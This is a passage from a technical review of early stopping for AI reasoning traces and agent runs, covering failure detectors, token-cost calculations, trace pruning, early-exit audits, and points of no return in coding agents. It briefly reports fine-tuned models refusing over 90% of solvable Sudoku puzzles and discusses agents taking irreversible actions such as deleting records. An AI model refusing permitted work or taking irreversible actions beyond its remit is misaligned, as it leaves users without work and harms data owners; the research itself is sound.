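The training method matters here. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on a fixed set of correct solutions and refusals, both models did well on Countdown but refused more than 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

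CaRL's responses were 16% shorter on AIME and 25% shorter on GPQA. But the artificial refusals come after the full reasoning of a failed attempt, and the reward is the same however long the model takes to refuse. CaRL therefore trains a model more directly to withhold doubtful answers than to stop early.

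## How much computation is saved, and how many correct answers are lost?

A good detector of failing traces could cut the number of tokens used per correct answer by about a third, while a weak one can increase that number. Published savings are as high as 85%, but most come from voting over hundreds of traces or from ending traces that already have an answer.

### The cost of one correct answer

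Suppose software retries a problem until an answer passes an automatic check. Without early stopping, 60% of attempts succeed after 10,000 tokens and 40% fail after 30,000. A detector stops 90% of the failing attempts at 12,000 tokens, but it also stops 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded, at 5,000 tokens.

| | Tokens for 100 attempts | Correct answers | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
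| No stopping | 60 · 10,000 + 40 · 30,000 = 1,800,000 | 60 | 30,000 |
| Every failure stopped at 12,000 | 60 · 10,000 + 40 · 12,000 = 1,080,000 | 60 | 18,000 |
| Imperfect detector | 54 · 10,000 + 6 · 5,000 + 36 · 12,000 + 4 · 30,000 = 1,122,000 | 54 | about 20,800 |

When the software can retry, a false abort adds fairly little to token use. If the detector still caught the same share of failures, it could abort up to 43% of the attempts that would have succeeded before token use rose above 30,000. Without retries, the software would use 38% fewer tokens and lose 6 of its 60 correct answers.

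To catch 80% of failures, the middle-of-trace probes described earlier, with an AUROC of about 0.72, would flag roughly 51% of successes, which is worse than the 43% above. In this example, that raises the average to about 36,000 tokens per correct answer. A stricter threshold that aborts only 5% of successes would catch about a fifth of failures and bring the average to 28,700, a saving of 4%.

Running the detector also uses tokens. Generating a 20-token trial answer every 500 tokens adds 4%, which raises token use with the imperfect detector from 20,800 to about 21,600. A trial answer to a programming problem may take 600 tokens. At the same interval, these checks would more than double token use, to about 45,700, and it would be more efficient to skip them.

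The example also assumes that the software can stop failures optimistically early. A problem that the model solves 60% of the time has no capability gaps, so its failures are PITs or near misses. In the rollout census, half of the PIT steps came after the first 70% to 75% of the trace. If the software stopped each failure at 70%, or 21,000 tokens, a correct answer would require 24,000 tokens on average, even with a perfect detector.

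Failures tend to run longer than successes, though perhaps not three times as long on the same problem. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that on 72% of the AIME 2025 problems that drew both right and wrong answers, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. For one AIME problem, *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) reports an average of 42,500 tokens for wrong traces and 35,300 for correct ones, a ratio of 1.2. At that ratio, stopping every failure 40% of the way through would save 27% of the computation per correct answer, compared with 40% in the example.

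With retries available, the software can also stop traces that are still recoverable. If a correct answer from a fresh start costs *C* tokens on average, and the current trace needs *n* more tokens to finish, then finishing is better than restarting only when:

V · *C* > *n*

If *C* is 20,000 and *n* is 8,000, the software should restart once the continuation value falls below 0.4.

### Why many parallel traces save more

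Voting over many traces of one problem takes a lot of computation. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Think with Confidence* that voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% but required 511 extra traces per question and 100 million extra tokens.

Stopping early is easier when several attempts vote on the answer. Stopping one by mistake removes a single vote, which usually leaves the final answer unchanged. The software can also compare attempts at the same problem, so a detector that responds only to the problem's difficulty won't be mistaken for one that tracks progress. Stopping some attempts also frees memory for the rest. *Hidden States as Early Signals* reports that in one set-up, attempts spent 40% of their generation time waiting.

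Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, drops traces in which the model seems unsure. It measures confidence at each token from the *k* most likely candidates:

confidence = −(1/*k*) · Σ log p(*v*)

The score is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low probabilities. DeepConf averages this score over the latest 2,048 tokens. For each problem, it first completes 16 traces and records the lowest average in each. It then sets a cutoff that either the top 90% or the top 10% of these traces would pass, and stops any later trace whose average falls below it. DeepConf chooses the answer by a vote among the remaining traces, weighted by confidence. It stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weight or the total reaches 512 traces.

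| Model and contest | Plain vote of 512 | Keep about 90%: accuracy (tokens saved) | Keep about 10%: accuracy (tokens saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.4% (41%) | 86.4% (69%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% (24%) | 77.6% (64%) |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% (34%) | 80.2% (53%) |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 63.6% (19%) | 64.5% (44%) |
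| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% (56%) | 97.9% (85%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% (32%) | 92.0% (76%) |

These savings include both dropped traces and traces that the software never started because the vote was already settled. The plain vote always used all 512 traces, so any adaptive method would appear to save computation by comparison.

Most of the dropped traces were probably not failing either. GPT-OSS-120B solves AIME 2025 problems 91.8% of the time in a single attempt. If the strict cutoff drops nine traces in ten, about 91% of the dropped traces would have been correct even if every trace it kept was correct. The vote could still produce the right answer without them because plenty of the remaining traces were correct.

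Later tests found smaller benefits. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with 128 traces per question, DeepConf-style filtering changed the vote's accuracy only marginally, except when only 10% of traces were kept, which left few to vote. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) proposes a method that uses changes in confidence, and it beat both plain voting and DeepConf-style scores in 15 of 16 settings. The margins can be small. With ten traces from DeepSeek-R1-8B, the proposed method scored 74.5%, compared with 72.7% for plain voting and 73.3% for DeepConf-style scores.

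Confidence is a less reliable guide when a model copies text from elsewhere. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) studied models that search for documents and found that copied passages reduced the differences in confidence between traces. Excluding the copied tokens restored the differences, but the confidence scores then separated right answers from wrong ones less well in nine of ten tests.

### Pruning by predicted success

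A more direct approach is to predict each trace's continuation value and drop the traces with the lowest values. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this with STOP, a method they present in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*. They sampled 32 rollouts from each training prefix and used the share that succeeded as the label. At run time, STOP starts 64 traces, pauses them at 2,048 tokens, scores them, and finishes only the 8 with the highest scores.

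The scorer adds a few trained tokens and a small adapter to the model and reuses the computation already stored for the prefix. Each check took 0.2 seconds, or 0.59% of generation time, compared with 3.37% for a separate judging model. Replacing the adapter with a simple classifier on the model's ordinary activations lowered the accuracy of the chosen traces on AIME 2024 from 36.7% to 31.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

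The next table shows the accuracy of individual traces. The last column follows from the others.

| Model and benchmark | All 64 traces | 8 kept by confidence | 8 kept by STOP | 56 dropped by STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 32.9% | 37.9% | 29.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 75.3% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 74.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 71.0% | 70.8% | 75.4% | 70.4% |
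| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 48.1% | 46.3% | 52.9% | 47.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 65.6% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 63.8% |

On mathematics problems, picking GPT-OSS-20B's traces by confidence did no better than keeping all of them. STOP did better everywhere, but the traces it dropped were nearly as likely as the average trace to reach the right answer. On AIME 2024, three-quarters of them would have done so. Few of the dropped traces can have been unrecoverable at 2,048 tokens, though Bi and colleagues describe them as futile.

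The token savings are little evidence of how well the scorer picks traces, since almost any rule that finishes 8 of 64 traces would save about as much. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B's traces averaged about 9,300 tokens. STOP saved 69% of the tokens, and dropping 56 of the 64 traces at random would save 68%.

Better selection of traces can still help when the total budget is fixed, because a system can start more traces and finish only the promising ones. In a mathematics competition with 50 problems and a five-hour limit on one GPU, a system built on GPT-OSS-120B scored 39 without pruning. It scored 42 when it cut 24 traces to 8, and 43 when it cut 16 to 8.

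### Savings from ending finished reasoning

Most published savings on single traces come from early exit, which mainly shortens attempts that would have succeeded. A 40% saving from early exit therefore can't be used to estimate how much futility stopping could save.

Early exit also loses correct answers. *CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaging over five sets of mathematics and science problems. The last column of the table is the tokens saved divided by the correct answers lost.

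| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved | Tokens saved per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.6% | | |
| Answer Convergence | 36.1% | 83% | 24,000 |
| Dynasor | 57.4% | 33% | 37,000 |
| TRACE | 59.7% | 47% | 80,000 |
| PUMA | 63.0% | 24% | 126,000 |
| DEER | 64.5% | 19% | Almost no answers lost |

With the penalty of 0.00001 per token used earlier, a correct answer counts as much as 100,000 tokens, and only PUMA and DEER do better than letting the model finish. Answer Convergence saves the most tokens because it stops when successive trial answers first agree, which is often too soon. On one set of competition problems, answers taken at the first agreement were 10.4 points less accurate than those from the full traces. Liu and colleagues' own method lets the model continue after this point but makes words such as "Wait" less likely. Its milder version saved 21% of tokens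 and raised average accuracy to 66.5%.

### An audit of ten methods

The November 2026 audit by Nguyen and colleagues tested ten early-exit methods on five models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters, using eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and factual accuracy. For each question, the model wrote one full trace, and the researchers replayed the same trace for every method, revealing only the text up to the current point. The token counts include trial answers.

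Methods that worked for one model often failed for another. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics and science.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| PUMA | 79.9% | 65.1% | 72.0% |
| DEER | 77.3% | 68.6% | 71.5% |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1% | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0% | 57.2% | 28.6% |
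| No reasoning | 38.1% | 46.9% | 29.7% |

PUMA lost 2.5 points of accuracy on GPT-OSS-20B and 15.1 on Qwen3.5-4B. Part of the loss may come from the test setup, since the researchers used PUMA's original trained detector and ran the training-free methods with their default settings. Statistical Early Exit preserved accuracy but saved little computation, because it behaved almost like full reasoning.

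Results varied as much between tasks. DEER raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on programming problems from 51.0% to 52.8% but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 53.0% to 44.5%. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% with DEER and 52.4% with no reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the methods with an oracle that uses the answer key to choose, for each question, the smallest of several fixed token budgets at which the model answers correctly. On mathematics and science, the oracle raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 82.4% to 89.4% with fewer tokens than full reasoning. They scored each method by multiplying the share of the oracle's gain over no reasoning that the method achieved by the ratio of the oracle's token count to the method's. The best scores on mathematics and science ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, depending on the model. On programming, the best scores were below 0.15 for four of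 the five models, and on factual questions Qwen3.5-9B's best score was 0.006.

These scores probably exaggerate the room for improvement, because the oracle counts a lucky guess at any budget as a success. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question at five different budgets has a 97% chance of being right at least once. This matters most for the factual benchmarks, which consist of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

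### Correct answers that disappear

More reasoning usually helps, but the audit found that a model can also go from a correct answer to a wrong one by continuing to reason. When one method had stopped at a correct answer, the researchers checked the answers that other methods got later in the same trace. For GPT-OSS-20B, 0.8% of these later answers were wrong on AIME 2026, 3.6% on MATH500, and 13.3% on GPQA.

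Some reversals happen by chance, because the model samples a new answer each time. To allow for this, Nguyen and colleagues picked random stopping points and sampled eight answers at each. They fitted the best non-decreasing curve and compared the observed drops with the drops that sampling noise alone would produce around that curve. The observed drops were larger in every setting, by 1.2 percentage points on average and by 3.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B on one factual benchmark.

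The average effect is small, but it undermines methods that search for the shortest sufficient prefix by repeatedly halving the trace. Such a search assumes that if a prefix leads to a correct answer, every longer prefix does too. But stopping too soon caused most of the wrong answers for most methods on the two models whose failures the paper breaks down.

### How much could a perfect rule save?

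Guan and colleagues used their measurements along 92,448 traces to estimate the best possible trade-off between tokens and accuracy for three strategies. Routing decides in advance whether to use full reasoning or none. A fixed budget sets a token cap for each question. Dynamic early exit chooses a separate stopping point for each trace. For every average token budget, they used the answer key to find the choices that gave the highest accuracy.

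| Strategy, with perfect choices | Budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy | Budget at which it is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% | 94.2% |
| Fixed budget per question | 35.0% | about 76% | 87.2% |
| Dynamic early exit | 14.2% | about 81% | 58.6% |

Full reasoning scored 72.3%. The best token caps must do at least as well as the best routing, because a cap can reproduce any routing decision. Separate stopping points must do at least as well as caps, because they can reproduce any cap. The sizes of the gaps had to be measured, and they suggest that most of the potential saving requires decisions made while the model is writing. The researchers tested one existing method of each type, and all three fell short of the best possible results.

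The limits in the table are too optimistic because they rely on picking the best of many noisy measurements. Each measurement used 16 sampled answers, and an average trace was measured at about 32 points. If the true accuracy were 50% at every point, the highest measured value would typically be around 75%. The same bias affects the finding that full reasoning ended, on average, 9 percentage points below its measured peak.

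The 14.2% figure also includes some futility stopping, because with perfect choices, a trace uses no tokens if no point in it yields a correct answer. The paper does not separate this saving from the saving on traces that succeed, so it does not estimate how much futility stopping alone could save.

### Reasoning that continues after a forced stop

Inserting the end-of-thinking marker doesn't always end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that a model may keep working on the problem in its answer and later write a second marker of its own. With DEER, one of two early-exit methods they tested on four models, this happened in 34% of QwQ-32B's answers and 16% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's, averaged over five benchmarks, but in only 1% to 2% for the other two models. It never happened in the traces they examined that had ended naturally.

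The text before the second marker resembles ordinary reasoning. It contains words such as "Wait", and it tends to be longer when the early exit removed more reasoning. The model apparently does some of the reasoning that the early exit was meant to skip. A count of reasoning tokens excludes this extra text because it is part of the answer.

| Model and method | Reduction in reasoning tokens | Reduction in reasoning and answer tokens |
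|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DEER | 22% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Dynasor | 45% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 44% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B, Dynasor | 57% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 32% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B, Dynasor | 64% | 40% |

(The percentages follow from the average token counts in the paper.)

Koh and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when computing the next one. Increasing attention to the inserted marker made second markers less common and answers shorter. It also lowered accuracy on some of the affected problems, from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH-500 for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The extra reasoning had therefore been compensating for stopping too early.

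Adding a phrase before the marker to introduce the answer worked better for this model. It cut the average answer under DEER from 1,252 tokens to 444 and raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.6%. Futility stopping avoids the problem if the software ends generation, because the model then writes no answer in which to continue reasoning.

### Tokens, time and test conditions

Generating fewer tokens does not always save time. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to end its reasoning once its answer had settled. On MATH-500, the model used 40% fewer tokens and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. In a timing test on 100 problems, the median time per problem fell by 42%, from 13.25 to 7.66 seconds, when the GPU handled one problem at a time. With 32 at a time, the total time fell by only 7%, from 324 to 302 seconds. DEER took 521 seconds, longer than letting every trace finish.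 The gain was probably small because a GPU can extend 32 traces almost as quickly as a few, so ending some early saves little time unless new ones take their place.

Many token counts leave out some of the computation. Guan and colleagues exclude the computation needed to decide when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues count the tokens in trial answers but assume that storing and reloading the earlier computation adds no overhead. Bi and colleagues' check takes very little computation to run, but training it required 32 rollouts for every prefix.

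The results also depend on the tasks. Brown and colleagues' model saved 43% of tokens on grade-school problems but only 13% on GPQA. On another set of science and mathematics problems, it saved 49% and lost 3.7 points of accuracy.

The token limit can make a small loss in accuracy look like a gain. Under a 16,384-token limit, early exit raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 93.9% to 94.4% when the researchers counted unfinished traces as wrong. When they instead prompted the model to answer from those traces, early exit lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 94.7%.

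## Do agents that act over many steps also pass a point of no return?

Failed runs by coding agents also reach a point from which success is very unlikely, often around the middle of the run. In most of the runs measured, the largest drop in the chance of success came no later than the agent's first edit to a file. The cause was usually a wrong idea rather than an action the agent couldn't undo. Agents that send messages, spend money or change shared data can also do lasting harm, but existing experiments on early stopping barely test this.

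### When an action changes something outside the text

An agent is a language model that works in rounds. In each round, the model writes an action, such as a shell command or a click on a web page. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next action.

In pure reasoning, a perfect model can always write a correction to a mistake if it has enough tokens left, but an agent may also have to undo the mistake's effects, and sometimes it can't. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. If the solution needs that box, the continuation value is 0 even for a perfect model.

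*Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore separates the agent's context from the state of the world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting the text, but it can roll back the world only if the agent's actions allow it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- someone has a full record of that state
- the agent has the authority to write it back
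- no outsider has seen or acted on the change

A deleted public message fails the last condition because its readers may remember it. Restoring a file from a saved copy can also erase a colleague's later work. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call and put 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. One of the two later reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and changed 67 to a less reversible rating and 6 to a more reversible one.

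For an agent, a prefix includes the environment as well as the text, so a rollout from a prefix has to start with the files and other conditions that the agent had at that point.

### The value of a half-finished software task

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran such rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B with thinking mode off and could take up to 100 steps, each consisting of an action and its result. It succeeded in 68% of attempts at 150 tasks. The researchers studied 47 failed runs, all on tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts, which excludes most failures caused by a lack of ability.

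To restore the environment, software started a clean container (an isolated copy of the system and its files) and repeated the agent's recorded commands. After each command, it compared the output and the changed files with the record, and rejected the run if they didn't match. Of 94 runs, 70 passed. The other 24 printed values that change every time, such as random tokens.

The software saved snapshots during each run. From each snapshot, the agent continued several times with its original text and its remaining steps, and the task's tests graded the results. These grades give the continuation value V(*t*) after step *t*. Measuring a failed run took 331 continuations on average.

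The decisive step is the one with the largest drop, V(*t* − 1) − V(*t*), on a smoothed curve that never rises. The point of no return is the first step from which the upper confidence bound on V stays at or below 0.15. In practice, all 24 continuations had to fail, which puts the bound at about 0.10.

The point of no return came a median of 6 steps after the decisive step. In the 17 runs where a single drop made up at least half of the loss, the median gap was 2 steps. In the other 30, which the paper calls erosions, the loss was more gradual and the median gap was 13 steps.

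One of the sudden losses came in a run on the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5, the agent was reading the part of the code with the bug. At step 6, it decided that the fix belonged elsewhere and searched for a different part. Its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32, although the search had changed nothing and the agent was free to go back.

In one run, a second, weaker agent based on Qwen3.5-9B lost its chance of success gradually. The decisive step was step 6, and the point of no return was step 50. The agent began with a 29% chance of success, which fell by only about 8 percentage points at step 6. That drop is smaller than the typical chance difference between two samples of 32, so "decisive" is too strong a word. The agent did not edit a file until step 85, so it lost the task while it was still exploring the code and using up its steps.

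Decisive steps are hard to locate in general. In simulations on curves with a known largest drop, the researchers' method found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Its estimate of the point of no return is more reliable but can also be wrong. In one run, the method placed that point at step 76, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. The definition of a point of no return rules this out, but the search works backward from the first step it certifies and does not recheck later ones.

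These failures resemble those in mathematics, where models often commit to a wrong path long before the correct answer becomes unreachable. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the first edit. Most decisive steps were reads, as were most steps overall, and only 6% were edits.

However, the point of no return came earlier than in mathematics. The median was about 48% of the way through the run, according to the paper's run-by-run tables, compared with 70% to 75% for PIT steps in the rollout census. The step limit may explain some of the difference. When the researchers gave continuations of ten runs a fresh 100 steps, the decisive step moved later in four of them. For the weaker agent, it moved later in all ten.

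### Do judge models name the same step?

Shen and colleagues also gave the failed runs to four OpenAI models and asked each to identify the earliest error that contributed to the failure. They included ten successful runs as a check.

| Judge | Before the largest drop | At the drop | After the drop | After the point of no return | "No mistake" | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
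| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 | 3 of 10 |

Only 7 of the 188 answers (4%) matched the step where the drop was measured. Measurement noise accounts for part of this, since even a perfect judge might match that step only about 28% of the time. GPT-6 Astra came within three steps of the measured step in 32% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11% and o3 in 4%.

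The judges also disagreed with each other. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer as o3 in 9 of the 57 runs, as GPT-5.5 in 15, and as GPT-6.1 Sol in 52, so Astra and Sol hardly count as separate opinions. A person with a software background did no better at finding the drop. This person marked 23 steps in 30 failed runs, and 2 of those steps were at the drop.

In the Matplotlib run, three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 chose a passing test at step 49. In the weaker agent's run, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the first edit, at step 85, which came 35 steps after the point of no return. GPT-5.5 and o3 found no mistake.

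As in mathematics, judges and rollouts measure different things. The success rate fell by 20 points or more at only 9 of the 162 steps that the judges named.

The difference matters if software acts on the judge's answer. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting at the step GPT-6 Astra names would lower the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 37%, partly because it would restart many runs that were going to succeed. They estimate that the rate would rise to 57% if the software instead restarted once a fresh attempt had a clearly better chance than continuing. The 57% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the software never restarts a run that would have succeeded. In a test with 240 real restarts of failed runs, 39% of the restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

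### Aborting runs on a probe's warning

Rollouts take far too much computation for live use, so Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes instead. They tested three models with up to 7 billion parameters on TextCraft, a game about making items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each of the first six rounds, a probe estimated the risk of failure from the model's activations. The software aborted the run if the estimate exceeded the threshold for that round.

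Recall here means the share of eventually successful runs that pass every check, not the share of failures that a detector catches, as it usually does. At 90% recall, the software aborts one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded.

Because false aborts can add up over repeated checks, the researchers tried 46,656 combinations of limits for the six rounds and chose the one that saved the most tokens while keeping recall above the target. On new tasks, average recall was within 2.4 percentage points of the target.

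A formal guarantee requires a separate sample of successful runs. Even a rule that aborts nothing needs at least *n* successes to certify a given recall with 95% confidence:

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(recall)

That is 59 successes for 95% recall and 299 for 99%.

| Environment and model | Tokens saved at 90% recall | Tokens saved at 95% recall | Best single check at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
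| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 22.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 2.8% |

These are shares of all tokens the agents generated, including those in successful runs. In the best case, tokens per success fall by about 56%, even after accounting for the lost successes.

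Some of the signal probably reflects task difficulty, as it did in mathematics. On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B already had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round, when the agent had done very little. The researchers did not compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. On WebShop, however, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, so that probe seems to have detected something that happened during the run.

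Activations also helped more with agents than in mathematics, where simple text features nearly matched a probe. At 95% recall on WebShop, the probe saved 41.6% of Qwen3-1.7B's tokens, while a monitor of visible behaviour saved 9.9%. The monitor used only five simple features, such as token counts and error messages, so a better one might narrow the gap.

### Asking the agent whether it can still succeed

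Some agents can give a useful warning that their own run will fail. *BAGEN* recorded complete runs by five models on Sokoban, SWE-bench, a search task and a warehouse simulation. It then showed each model its own run up to each turn and asked how much more of its budget it would need, or whether success was impossible. The stopping rule ends a run the first time the model answers "impossible".

| Model | False-abort rate | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped |
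|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.2% | 28.2% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 55.7% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 49.6% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.9% | 38.8% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.6% | 64.1% | 58% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro saved almost twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.7 with only slightly more false aborts. Qwen3-235B did worse than Gemini and Sonnet on both measures. But each model judged its own runs, so the results depend on differences between the runs as well as on how well each model judged them.

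The false-abort rate measures how often the rule is wrong at individual points in successful runs, not the share of successful runs it stops. Over whole runs, the rule lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would lose 7% of its successes with a 4.2-point drop, which is 93% recall as Ruan and colleagues define it.

The savings cover only the tokens in failed runs, so they are not comparable with the 60.2% from the probes. They also come from replayed runs, and a live system would need extra tokens to ask the question at every turn.

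The models' predictions were usually too optimistic. Even after a failing run had used 60% of its budget, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time. The savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the search task, where most runs ended before the model produced any warning.

### What remains after a stop

A stopped coding agent leaves behind edited files that may be useful. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop failing runs on SWE-bench Verified. The agent then started over without the earlier text, but could apply the old edits as a patch. With the monitor allowed to stop up to about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, this method raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from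 the saved work.

The software could keep an agent's files and discard its reasoning, but this option depends on the environment. In a mathematics trace, the useful work and the wrong idea are part of the same text, so keeping one risks keeping the other.

With a stricter limit of 5% of successful runs, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. For Qwen3.6-27B it saved 20.4%, while a rule that only counted steps saved 11.4%. Length therefore provides much of the signal, as it does in mathematics.

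Other software can return an agent to an earlier point in the same run. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and keeps a memory of previous attempts. But restoring the environment cannot reverse effects outside it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, few systems can undo external effects such as payments or deletions. Two widely used benchmarks, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether the agent could undo a wrong one.

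Irreversible actions also change the stopping rule. In pure reasoning, the value of giving up, *r*, can stay the same throughout a trace. For an agent, it can fall suddenly. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, where success is worth 1 and stopping before it deletes the old records is worth 0.3. Once it has deleted them, stopping or failing leaves the company with incomplete data, worth −0.2. If the chance of success is 10% throughout, continuing is worth:

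0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−0.2) = −0.08

Before the deletion, stopping is clearly better, but afterward continuing is better unless the agent could do further damage, even though the chance of success has not changed. A check is therefore most valuable just before an action that the agent cannot undo.

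## What can a reader conclude from a trace that went on after the answer was lost?

Once a model has lost its chance of a correct answer, the text it goes on to write is almost worthless as evidence for the answer it gives. By definition, none of the checks or alternatives in that part of a PIT brought the measured success rate back above the threshold. A reader who has only the text can't tell where that part begins, because models write the same kinds of checks in traces that succeed.

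### When does a model settle on its answer?

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located this moment in traces from GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on mathematics, logic and science problems. They cut each trace after every sentence, ended the reasoning there and had the model answer immediately. Each time, they recorded the probability of the first token of the full trace's final answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in this probability the commitment boundary.

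In GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually accounted for most of the change. Gemma-4 settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the benchmark, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%.

To test whether later text still influenced the outcome, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 and asked for the answer again.

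| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The set-up favours this result because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the text after the boundary was changed, but had no later text to use when the text before the boundary was changed. The model does use the later text, since changing half of the numbers in it altered 28% of the answers.

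Some of the stability also comes from identifying commitment in hindsight. If a model settles on 12, switches to 15 and ends there, the probability of 15 rises most at the switch, so the earlier commitment to 12 isn't counted. The researchers also kept only traces in which reasoning had raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Their results are therefore better evidence about successful reasoning than about how models settle on wrong answers.

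Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied the same question without forcing answers. They tracked every candidate answer that eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, wrote in their mathematics traces. The next candidate confirmed the previous one more than 90% of the time. For most models, a right answer replaced a wrong one less than 2% of the time. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The 2% figure understates the value of checking because it includes checks on answers that were already right.

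The wording doesn't show where the answer was lost either. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after that point as before it.

A visible check is evidence only if it appears more often in right traces than in wrong ones:

odds of being right after seeing the check = odds before · P(check | right) / P(check | wrong)

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and 90% of the traces with right answers end with a check that confirms the answer. If 80% of the traces with wrong answers also end with such a check, seeing one raises the chance that the answer is right from 70% to only 72%.

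### Settling on an answer and losing the right one

A commitment boundary differs from a PIT step. A model that settles on the right answer has a continuation value near 1, and the rest of its trace is redundant. A model can also lose its chance of reaching the right answer before it settles on any answer, as one coding agent did when it used up its steps exploring. And a model that has settled on a wrong answer may still have a fair chance of revising it. Rollouts from the boundary, graded against the answer key, would distinguish these cases. Scalena and colleagues instead compared forced answers with the model's own final answer.

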